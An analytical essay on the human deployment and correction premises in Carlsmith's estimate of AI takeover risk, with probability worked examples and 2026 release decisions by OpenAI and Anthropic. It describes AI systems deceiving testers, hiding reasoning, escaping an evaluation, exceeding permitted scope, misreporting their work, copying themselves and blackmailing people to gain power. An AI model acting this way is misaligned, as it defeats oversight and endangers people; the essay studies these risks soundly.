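# Human deployment and correction premises in multi-premise estimates of AI takeover risk

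## Where human conduct enters the six-premise argument

Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence could permanently take power away from humanity, and a few have tried to estimate how likely this is. One method is to split a takeover into steps, assign each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Several steps concern whether anyone can build dangerous systems and how hard it is to make them safe. Others depend on human conduct, because people would have to deploy unsafe systems and then fail to stop them.

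The best-known estimate of this sort comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, though in the forum post that announced it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he presented the contents as his own "rough, unstable" views and not the institution's. The argument has six premises, each with a number attached, which makes it unusually easy to disagree with in a precise way. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) to put their own numbers on the same premises, as Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

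### The machines in question

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for three properties. *Advanced capability* means that a system beats the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A thermostat does not plan at all. Carlsmith deliberately defined the class broadly enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in aggregate, and he asks readers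 to remember this when they assign probabilities.

In his usage, "misaligned" is narrower than "faulty". A trading program that loses money because it mispredicted a share price has failed, but its objective was the one its designers intended. Its behaviour would be misaligned if the failure came from its objectives. He compares this to the difference between an employee who gives a bad presentation and one who steals from the company.

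Much misaligned behaviour does not threaten anyone's control. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. People may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power. If it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to take it off the grid, that would be *misaligned power-seeking*, an attempt to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. The reason to expect such attempts is that power helps with almost any objective, so a planner with bad objectives and a good model of the world will usually have some use for it. Carlsmith treats this hypothesis, called instrumental convergence, as an empirical claim that could fail in practice, and he lists it among the places where his abstractions are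 most likely to mislead.

Carlsmith's standard of safety is that a system be *practically aligned* (he writes "practically PS-aligned", with PS for power-seeking), meaning that it will not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives. This is weaker than requiring it to behave well in every physically possible situation. People partly control which inputs a system receives, so even this apparently technical property depends a little on how they behave.

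### Six premises and a product

Everything in the argument has a deadline of 2070, and each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true. In plain words, with Carlsmith's figures of April 2021:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically aligned in use than to build ones that would not be, but that are still "superficially attractive to deploy": 40%.
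4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together they do more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which is to say that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.051. This is the source of the figure people usually quote, roughly 5% by 2070.

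Carlsmith regarded this number as a lower bound, since a takeover could happen without every premise being true, and said he would add a percentage point or two to account for that. When he tried low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also invited readers with other views of AI progress to replace his first premise with their own. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and keeps his other estimates gets about 8%.

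In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six premises, so the 65% and 40% for premises 4 and 5 come from the earlier calculation, whose result he revised within about a year.

### Why multiplying is allowed

The six premises are connected, unlike coin tosses, but their probabilities can still be multiplied if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. There are better objections than the lack of independence.

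A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. For three events the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the multiplication rule from a branching tree. Each factor is the probability of taking the next branch given the branches already taken, and the rule extends to any number of events.

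The University of Illinois' *Six Detailed Examples Using The Multiplication Rule* includes an example about late trains. There is a 45% chance that one train is late and, if it is, a 68% chance that the other is late too. The chance that both are late is therefore 0.45 × 0.68, or 30.6%.

If we add to the example that the second train is late on only half of all mornings, multiplying 0.45 by 0.50 gives 22.5%, which is too low. Bad weather that delays one train will often delay the other, so learning that the first is late should raise one's estimate of the chance that the second is late. The 68% already accounts for that connection. If the delays were independent, P(B | A) would equal P(B), and the same formula would still give the right answer.

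The chain rule is valid whether or not the events are connected, provided each probability is conditional on the premises before it. Carlsmith states his premises in this form, so the product follows from the numbers. But a person who assigns 65% to premise 4 may not have fully imagined a world in which the first three premises came true, and may have let doubts about them influence the estimate. Carlsmith lists this difficulty among several biases that might affect the method.

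Because the premises are conditional, the 40% on premise 5 is the chance that AI disempowers humanity in a world that has already built APS systems, deployed them, and suffered a trillion dollars of damage from their power-seeking. A person could think such a world very unlikely and still put a high number on premise 5. On his figures, the overall chance of disempowerment by this route is the product of the probabilities for the first five premises, about 5.4%.

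### Which premises are about people

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology. Premise 2 is about incentives, a word Carlsmith uses in an unusually broad sense. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest way to make one, he counts this as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a table that doesn't burn. His 20% of doubt about the premise comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful for the tasks people want done. That doubt is about what the tasks require, and only indirectly about anyone's decisions. The wording of the premise also changes within his report. At the start it concerns incentives "to build and deploy" these systems, but Carlsmith omits "and deploy" when he assigns the probability.

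Premise 3 is mostly about engineering, since it compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. Human conduct enters through the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy". A badly aligned system counts only if it would seek power once in use but looks good enough that someone with the authority to release it might do so. A household robot that keeps killing the cat is badly aligned, but it doesn't count because nobody will buy it. How good a system has to look depends on the tests people run, the risks they tolerate and what their competitors are doing.

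No premise states outright that people will deploy misaligned systems. Premise 4 begins with "some deployed APS systems", so it assumes deployment and makes a claim about the damage. (*Deployment* is the point at which a system moves from development and testing into real-world influence, even if that influence runs through people who follow its instructions.) For premise 4 to be true, people have to deploy such systems, the systems have to meet the circumstances that trigger their power-seeking, and the harm has to exceed a trillion dollars, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. The single figure of 65% covers all three conditions. Because the claim that humans deploy misaligned systems is spread over two premises, *deployment premise* refers from here on to premise 4 together with the "superficially attractive" clause of premise 3.

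People's efforts enter premise 5, the *correction premise*, only as having failed. The premise is that misaligned power-seeking grows despite those efforts until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith's report discusses the efforts in a section titled "Correction", his word for noticing misaligned power-seeking and preventing the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. Correction may be trivial, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

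That leaves premise 6, a judgement about value. At 95% it hardly moves the total.

Other versions of the argument make the human steps much harder to see. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sets out four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to pose the risk, some of those develop goals at odds with human goals, some of the misaligned systems seek power, and this leads to human disempowerment that amounts to existential catastrophe. Deployment and correction have no steps of their own, so whatever people do or fail to do has to fit inside the last step, between AI systems seeking power and gaining it. This is sensible for a review that concentrates on the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking, but it gives a reader who doubts the human part of the argument no number to dispute.

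In Carlsmith's version, human conduct enters through premises 4 and 5, the *human premises*. Their probabilities multiply to 26%, and those of premises 1 to 3 multiply to 20.8%. If both human premises were certain and the others unchanged, the total would be just under 20%, almost four times his estimate of about 5%.

The total is sensitive to the deployment and correction premises. A pessimist about human institutions who accepted Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four premises, but put 90% on each of these two, would get 16%. An optimist who put 20% on each would get 0.8%. Their estimates would differ by a factor of twenty even though they have the same view of the technology.

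The factor of four is rough because the technical and human premises overlap. The 40% for premise 3 already includes some allowance for human caution, through the "attractive" clause, which suggests that human conduct lowers the estimate by more than the 26% indicates. But premises 4 and 5 depend partly on how capable the systems are, which human conduct does not settle. I doubt that anyone could divide the six numbers into a purely technical part and a purely human one.

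The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 65% and the 40%. It is not obvious what would make each premise true, how Carlsmith arrived at his figures with no past takeovers to count, or why other people gave different figures for the same premises. Critics have also questioned the multiplication. Some hold that splitting an argument into stages lowers the answer, others that the premises are more closely linked than the numbers reflect, or that a takeover does not need both human failures. Thomas can do nothing about a late train, but people decide whether to deploy and correct AI systems, and some of them may read the estimate first. It is therefore unclear whether a choice that is still open can have a fixed probability.

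## The deployment premise

Carlsmith opens his discussion of deployment with a puzzle. If engineers could not build aeroplanes that reliably stayed in the air, few people would die in crashes, because few people would fly. People can respond to an unsafe technology by using it less, and the worse the possible accident, the more reason they have to do so. He expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, possibly safer than they need to be. Failures are also expensive for the companies responsible. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A great enough danger also threatens the decision-makers themselves, so everyone working on a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory.

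Arguing directly from "these systems are hard to align" to "these systems will do enormous damage" skips a step, because somebody has to deploy them. Carlsmith worries about systems that perform well, that people are eager to use, and that would seek power in circumstances their developers did not foresee or chose to risk.

Deployment is often gradual. OpenAI gave a few people access to its language model GPT-3 before opening it to others through an interface that the company still controlled. For simplicity, Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment and asks whether a system first meets its "bad inputs" (those on which it seeks power) before or after it. Meeting them before deployment is better, because developers watch a system more closely during testing and it can do less harm there. But a capable system might break out of its test environment and gain real-world influence that nobody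 decided to give it, which he calls *unintentional deployment*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* recounts a small example from 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Carlsmith thinks the larger risk comes from deployment that people choose.

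### What the decision-makers weigh

Carlsmith imagines a laboratory, company or government deciding what to do with a system that is in fact misaligned. The decision-makers could release the system, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think the system is to be aligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose if it is aligned and if it is not.

Decision-makers' beliefs about a system may be badly wrong. How wrong depends on how thoroughly they have examined it, how good their tests are, how closely the tests resemble real use, whether the system is misleading them, and whether they have seen this kind of failure before. Carlsmith says the benefits of release include profit, power, prestige, the thrill of scientific progress, cures for diseases, and the chance to keep up with or get ahead of a competitor. The drawbacks include an unreliable product,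 legal and reputational penalties, danger to the decision-makers and their families, and harm to everyone else.

Many of the benefits do not require the system to be aligned. It could earn money or design a useful drug for some time before it received an input that made it misbehave, and its owners might expect to contain any trouble. People could therefore release a system they suspected of being misaligned without being stupid or malicious.

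Carlsmith gives no equation for this, and he points out that real decision-makers need not calculate anything. But a simple version helps to show where the danger lies. Let *q* be the probability that the decision-makers give to misalignment, *B* their net gain if the system is aligned, and *L* their net loss if it is not. If keeping the system in the laboratory is worth nothing either way, they will release it when:

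(1 − q) × B > q × L

Suppose that a company would gain $10 billion from an aligned system and lose $50 billion from a misaligned one. It should release the system if it thinks the chance of misalignment is below about 17%. If misalignment would cost society as a whole $1 trillion, while the gain stayed the same, release would be worthwhile for society only if the chance were below about 1%. At a 10% chance of misalignment, the company would expect to gain $4 billion by releasing the system, while society's expected loss would be $91 billion. If the company thought it would make money even from a misaligned system, *L* would be negative and it would release the system whatever the value of *q*.

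### Four pressures towards release

The gap between 17% and 1% is what economists call an *externality*, harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions, which continue partly because most of the harm falls on others. He says the comparison is imperfect because emitters suffer little from their own emissions, and only after a delay, whereas a severe AI failure could quickly hurt the people who caused it, which ought to make them more careful. But any single release may add only slightly to the danger, even if many releases together add up to a catastrophe. Some people also knowingly risk death for power, military victory or scientific discovery.

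Competition makes this worse, because alignment work takes time away from making a system more capable. A developer with a secure lead might use it to run more tests, but one whose lead is in doubt might cut testing short. Its rivals might then do the same, until every developer has to accept more risk or drop out. Carlsmith does not treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also gain a great deal from being first to market, but regulation, legal liability and market forces have mostly kept them from racing to the bottom on safety. How reassuring this comparison is depends on whether AI developers face constraints as strong as those.

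His next risk factor is the *number of actors*. Once one developer can build APS systems, more will be able to over time, and some will be more careful than others. If each of 20 developers had a 10% chance of releasing a dangerously misaligned system, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Their decisions would not be independent, though. If alignment turned out to be easy, for instance, it would probably be easy for all of them, and 88% would be too high.

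Carlsmith also mentions the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction to go to whichever bidder has most overestimated the value of the prize. Similarly, the first developer to release an AI system of doubtful safety might well be the one that most overestimates its safety. Developers who spend less on alignment may also increase their systems' capabilities faster, in which case the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems. But the organisations with the most resources may be among the more responsible ones. The argument from numbers is good evidence that somebody will deploy a misaligned system, but weaker evidence of enormous damage, since a careless latecomer's system may not be very powerful.

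The demand for useful systems gives only limited reason for optimism. A system that misunderstands instructions or immediately cheats on its tasks has little use, and even reckless developers test their products. But the systems that pass these tests are the ones people most want to use, and good test performance doesn't establish that a system will behave well in every later situation, particularly if the world is changing quickly or the system keeps learning.

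Hadshar describes a healthcare screening system that was in use by 2019 despite having the wrong objective. Developers had trained it to predict the cost of patients' care. Because unequal access to healthcare meant less was spent on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. It did not seek power and was far from being an APS system.

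Carlsmith's main illustration of how usefulness encourages deployment is a thought experiment. Scientists genetically engineer chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer, invent clean energy technologies and devise winning political or military strategies. But they do not care about being helpful for its own sake, and would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment. At first they are well contained and cooperate. Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly produce a vaccine. Other people want to win elections or wars, or make a billion dollars. Those who refuse to use the chimpanzees fall behind those who do. As people use them for more purposes, the chimpanzees get opportunities to take power.

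The story is a good answer to the puzzle about planes. A plane that cannot stay in the air is useless, but a dangerous chimpanzee may be extremely useful until it turns on its employers. Nobody in the story has to be deceived, because people know the chimpanzees are dangerous and use them anyway.

But the story stipulates that the chimpanzees are enormously useful and disposed to seize power, which is close to assuming the first three premises. Their desires are fixed in advance, whereas AI developers have some influence over the objectives of the systems they build. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a different comparison, between humans' power over chimpanzees and AI's possible power over humans, when he notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The story also leaves out any government that might shut the laboratory or decide who may use it. It makes the temptation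 vivid, but even if some people gave in to it, the damage could be much less than a trillion dollars.

The remaining risk factor is *deception*. A system whose objectives extend beyond its tests may be able to pursue them better after deployment, which gives it a reason to behave well until then. It might even appeal to its developers' concern for its welfare, whether or not that concern was justified. Developers will know about this possibility and will probably catch clumsy attempts by weaker systems. Carlsmith replies that an adult who can spot a child's lies may miss those of a much cleverer adult.

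Selection for passing a test can produce behaviour that looks very much like cheating, even without any planning. He cites an example from simulated evolution. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test environment. When Ofria randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to hold back only some of the time, and some of the faster ones passed.

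Carlsmith nevertheless regards deliberate deception as a fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care about what happens after testing, deployment has to offer it enough to make deception worthwhile, and the testers have to miss what it is doing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 2026 report for Axios (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources to describe a widening gap between AI's power and human control. Some advanced systems conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it, according to the summary of the report in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. This is second-hand evidence from unnamed people, and a system may hide its reasoning without trying to get itself released. The evidence still makes a clean test result less reassuring, because developers have relied on reading that reasoning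 to find dangerous behaviour.

### What premise 4 requires

Premise 4 requires deployed systems to seek power in misaligned and "high-impact" ways. Carlsmith introduces the $1 trillion damage threshold with the word "say", so it indicates a rough scale rather than a precise test. For comparison, he puts the cost of the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 in the United States. The damage can be the total from many separate failures, none of which has to be a disaster by itself. But it has to come from misaligned power-seeking, so a trillion-dollar loss caused by an ordinary fault, or by criminals using an obedient AI system, would not count.

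Premise 3 could be true even if nobody deployed a misaligned APS system. But Carlsmith thinks that if premise 3 is true, the chance of large-scale failures "goes up a lot". If aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and there are strong incentives to build APS systems of some kind, then developers are probably building misaligned ones that at least some people want to use. He therefore puts the chance of large-scale failures, given premise 3, at 65%.

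He gives three reasons for the other 35%. First, he expects a good number of *warning shots*, cases in which a comparatively weak system seeks power and people notice and correct it before it does great harm. Premise 4 can be true only if the world fails to respond to them adequately. Second, the systems may be too limited in their abilities, or in how far ahead they plan, to do so much damage. Third, failures on this scale would be major mistakes, which developers have every incentive to avoid. This last reason is the puzzle about planes again, and it should carry less weight here than it did at the start, because under premise 3 the systems are already attractive to deploy despite such incentives.

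He doesn't go lower than 65% mostly because of how he expects people to behave. He expects the less responsible developers to use APS systems even at the risk of failure, and others to feel pressure to follow. He is pessimistic about international coordination and cites climate change as an example. He also doubts that developers will bear enough of the harm from their failures, since most of it would fall on future generations.

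Premise 4 requires early responses to fail, in addition to deployment, power-seeking and enormous damage. Two forecasters can agree on the 65% while assigning different probabilities to nearly all of these conditions. In this invented example, each probability assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| People deploy misaligned APS systems | 95% | 75% |
| Those systems meet inputs on which they seek power | 95% | 95% |
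| Early responses fail to stop the problem | 80% | 96% |
| The damage exceeds $1 trillion | 90% | 95% |
| All four | 65% | 65% |

Ana is almost sure that people will deploy the systems, and much of her hope rests on how they respond to the first incidents. Ben thinks people may well refuse to deploy them, but he has very little faith in anyone's ability to deal with the consequences if they do. If both learned that deployment was certain, Ana's estimate would rise only to 68%, while Ben's would rise to 87%. Nobody could have told from their original answers that the same news should move them by such different amounts.

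Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. He adds that one person forming their own view can stick to one interpretation, and that the overall probability of disempowerment is less ambiguous. That is reasonable, but the possible differences in interpretation limit how much we can learn by comparing people's answers to premise 4.

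Restating the premise can also remove the human decision. Hadshar pairs Carlsmith's premises with the nearest claims in her own review. Premise 4 becomes the claim that some capable, misaligned AI systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This version omits the word "deployed", the trillion-dollar figure and the failed early response, and the premise about incentives has no counterpart. Only the second row of the table above remains, and Ana and Ben agree on that row.

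Hadshar notes that her claims are not identical to Carlsmith's, and the human decision to deploy reappears briefly when she discusses systems that satisfy the letter of their objectives but not the intention. She writes that to cause large-scale harm, a flawed goal would have to be subtle enough for people still to deploy the system where the stakes are high, and then diverge extremely from what they intended. This is very close to Carlsmith's idea of a system that is "superficially attractive to deploy", but Hadshar mentions the condition only in passing and does not separately assess how likely people are to deploy such a system.

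### Release decisions in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were making decisions that resembled the ones in Carlsmith's model, though with less at stake. The cases below are evidence about how developers behave when they have worrying information and a product to sell. None of them makes premise 4 true, because none involves close to a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned power-seeking.

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and withheld a closely related model. The company announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI said that, with suitable tools and access, the model could discover new vulnerabilities and develop ways to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. This rating describes what the model can do, and a highly capable model may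 still be well aligned.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute before the public release is closer to Carlsmith's concern. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, so the results don't show how often the public version would act this way. They do illustrate a choice that the simple model leaves out, which is to release a system with restraints and rely on them to hold.

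In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. In tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and reports her observation that safety always involves a trade-off. In this case, Digital Trends reported that the new model was better at completing complex tasks and less inclined to give up, but worse at staying within the limits that users set.

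This is an example of a developer holding back a more useful system because it was less well aligned. The decision was relatively easy because the faults showed up in testing and OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. An assistant that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as altruistic reasons to wait. But it did have competition. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, noted that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out. It concluded that safety and alignment results were becoming a real threshold for release.

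Anthropic also announced a delay on 30 November, postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it had released updated versions of its most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, in recent months.

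On the favourable reading of these events, developers respond to danger roughly as people respond to unsafe planes. OpenAI gave up a planned product, and Anthropic accepted a delay before anything had gone wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". On this view the 35% should be larger, because developers are visibly acting on their incentives to avoid serious failures.

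A less favourable reading is that companies hold back only as far as their competitors allow. Some of what Amodei has said supports this. He described six weeks as substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He also called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. His company's strategy is to get AI companies to compete partly on safety, but a company following it still has to stay near the front.

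*Same Song, New Ticker*, from techtrenches.dev, makes the harshest version of this criticism. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Updated models went on sale on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic listed its shares. The prospectus had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The critic accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also mentions a longer delay that apparently hurt the company more. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result.

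That episode suggests that competition leaves some room for caution. The evidence fits the view that developers will delay by weeks or months when they are worried, and that how long they can wait depends on how close their rivals are. Carlsmith's account of competition already implies this. There would be more reason to revise his estimate if a developer withheld a very profitable system for years while its rivals went ahead, or knowingly released a model after clear evidence that it would seek power.

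Even a perfect record of responding to bad test results would not address his main concern. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because testers found something wrong with it. The release of a model that behaved well in every test but would later seek power would look like any other successful launch, and counting withheld models cannot show how many such releases there have been. The 2026 decisions are therefore better evidence of developers' willingness to act on known problems than of how much they know about their models.

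According to Business Today, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think the problems with their unreleased models can be fixed, others want to stop training new models, and some fear that executives will put commercial interests first. OpenAI replied that its additional safety requirements could slow future releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold models back even at a commercial cost. One proposal is to offer the strongest systems only for business, scientific and mathematical work. But Anthropic also warned that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe. If staff rely on an unreleased model to decide what to research or how to build its successor, it may already have the kind of influence that Carlsmith means by deployment.

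## The correction premise

Correction can fail because people do not notice that a system is seeking power, or because they notice but cannot stop it. Carlsmith's Bitcoin-wallet case is easy to correct because the laboratory's staff know what the system did, where it is running and how to switch it off. Once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, shutting down the original does not solve the problem, and nobody can be sure they have found every copy.

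Premise 5 applies after early efforts at correction have failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. The premise is that later efforts fail too. Carlsmith thinks humanity "might well" avert catastrophe, but not that this is guaranteed.

### The time available

Writers on AI risk often concentrate on *take-off*, the transition from AI somewhat beyond today's to AI that is far more capable and dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes several ideas that people tend to conflate. Take-off is fast if it takes little time, and discontinuous if it goes much faster than one would have predicted from past trends. It is concentrated if it leaves one group, or one AI system, with far more capability than anyone else. In an intelligence explosion, AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. In recursive self-improvement, a single system repeatedly upgrades itself.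 These can occur separately. For instance, take-off could be very fast without being concentrated if several companies kept pace with one another.

Unlike some people, Carlsmith does not think the danger depends on a dramatic take-off, and he does not assume one. But he thinks that speed makes correction harder. The world would have less experience of small failures before serious ones arrived, and more general upheaval to cope with. A given lead would also be a larger advantage, and the leader might be a misaligned system. A developer six months ahead would have about 1.4 times the capability of its nearest rival if capability doubled every year, and 64 times if it doubled every month.

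### Why warning shots may not suffice

Weak systems are easier to stop than strong ones, and they are worse at judging when somebody will catch them. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots if alignment is a real problem, and researchers may provoke them deliberately in contained environments. He thinks these warnings ought to alarm everyone, and that earlier ones are better because they leave more time to work out what went wrong. He does not count failures such as GPT-3 giving false information as warning shots. The most worrying behaviour is to act aligned in testing while planning to seek power later, and only a fairly sophisticated system can do that.

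Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, concluded in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't go ahead with systems that keep failing in confusing ways. Carlsmith thinks Garfinkel expects too much from such warnings.

People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it not to lie, or only to avoid lies that the developer can detect. The test results improve either way. The training might even teach the system more about which lies are detectable.

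The warnings may also become rare while the underlying problem remains. A more capable system can better predict which attempts at gaining power would fail, so it makes fewer of them, whatever its objectives. Developers could take this decline to mean that they had fixed the problem, or that the earlier misbehaviour came from a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that understanding that power is useful may require much the same grasp of the world as understanding how to avoid getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy, visible power-seeking could be very short or might never happen, even if AI progress as a whole were gradual.

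People may also understand the warnings and go ahead anyway. Carlsmith finds it plausible that every reasonably cautious developer will eventually know that existing systems tend to seek power in realistic circumstances, and that other people will still use them. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, yet climate change was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledges that harm from AI might be easier to trace to whoever caused it. That difference is important because people find it much easier to act against a culprit they can identify.

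### From seeking power to keeping it

A system that escapes correction still has to compete for power with people and other systems. Carlsmith stresses that a takeover does not require one system to rule the world. No single person or institution rules it now, yet chimpanzees are still powerless. He would consider the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and also drove most scientific, technological and economic growth.

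How much power such systems gained would depend on their opposition as well as their own abilities. Defenders will have better tools by then, including AI tools, and a system that beats the best human at some task may still lose to a well-equipped organisation. Carlsmith discusses ways a system might gain power, partly to show how many obstacles each one involves. More computing power would let it run more copies of itself, but a chip factory costs billions of dollars. New technology may need laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments, all of which are hard to hide. A system could steal or earn money, and it could get people to work for it by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. Much of this need not look like an attack, since a system could also gain power by selling useful goods and services.

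Carlsmith can imagine a series of worsening failures, in which deployed systems steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and people manage to contain each one. A serious incident could also change the conditions for the next, because companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might agree on bans that would have seemed impossible in calmer times. He calls these cycles of incident and response *corrective feedback loops*.

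People have limited their use of dangerous or ethically troubling technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cutbacks in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, though Carlsmith suspects that the cutbacks did more harm than good. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than happened. People have also held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. Cloning is the least helpful comparison, because few people stand to gain much from it, whereas premise 2 already assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, since states had obvious military reasons to want them.

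Feedback loops can be too slow if capabilities grow quickly. They can also fail because of the *alignment tax*, the extra resources or lost capability involved in making a system safe. If the tax is high, careful developers fall behind careless ones, and people who use aligned systems to defend against misaligned ones are also at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might also behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power is still too risky, then seek it once other systems have disrupted society enough to improve its chances. Carlsmith concludes that an adequate response would probably have to address at least one of the original causes: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to use these systems, or the number of actors able to take the risk.

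If people could not remove a system, or thought that removing it would do too much damage, they might end up sharing power with it. The system might have made so many copies of itself that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that would make a long conflict ruinous. People might then compromise with it or confine it to some limited domain. Humanity would have kept some of its power, so Premise 5 would be false for as long as the arrangement lasted. Carlsmith doubts that it would last, because a system with long-term goals that had already taken power once would have reasons to take more, and its continued presence would give it opportunities to do so.

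### Where the 40% comes from

Carlsmith justifies the 40% in a few sentences. One reason for a lower number is that there is "a very big difference" between a trillion dollars of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity, especially if take-off is slow. By the estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States sixteen times the threshold in premise 4, which gives some idea of how much damage a society can absorb. One reason for a higher number is that a world that had suffered this much from misaligned power-seeking would already be in dire trouble. It might then respond effectively, but he considers this far from certain.

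Carlsmith did not derive the figure from a model, and no base rate exists because there have been no trillion-dollar disasters of this kind. His two considerations are good reasons to avoid a number near 0% or 100%, but they don't rule out 25% or 60%. With his other premises unchanged, those figures would give totals of 3.2% and 7.7%. He asks readers to hold all his numbers "very lightly" and says he offers them mostly to communicate his best guesses and make disagreement more productive.

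### Other actors as a check

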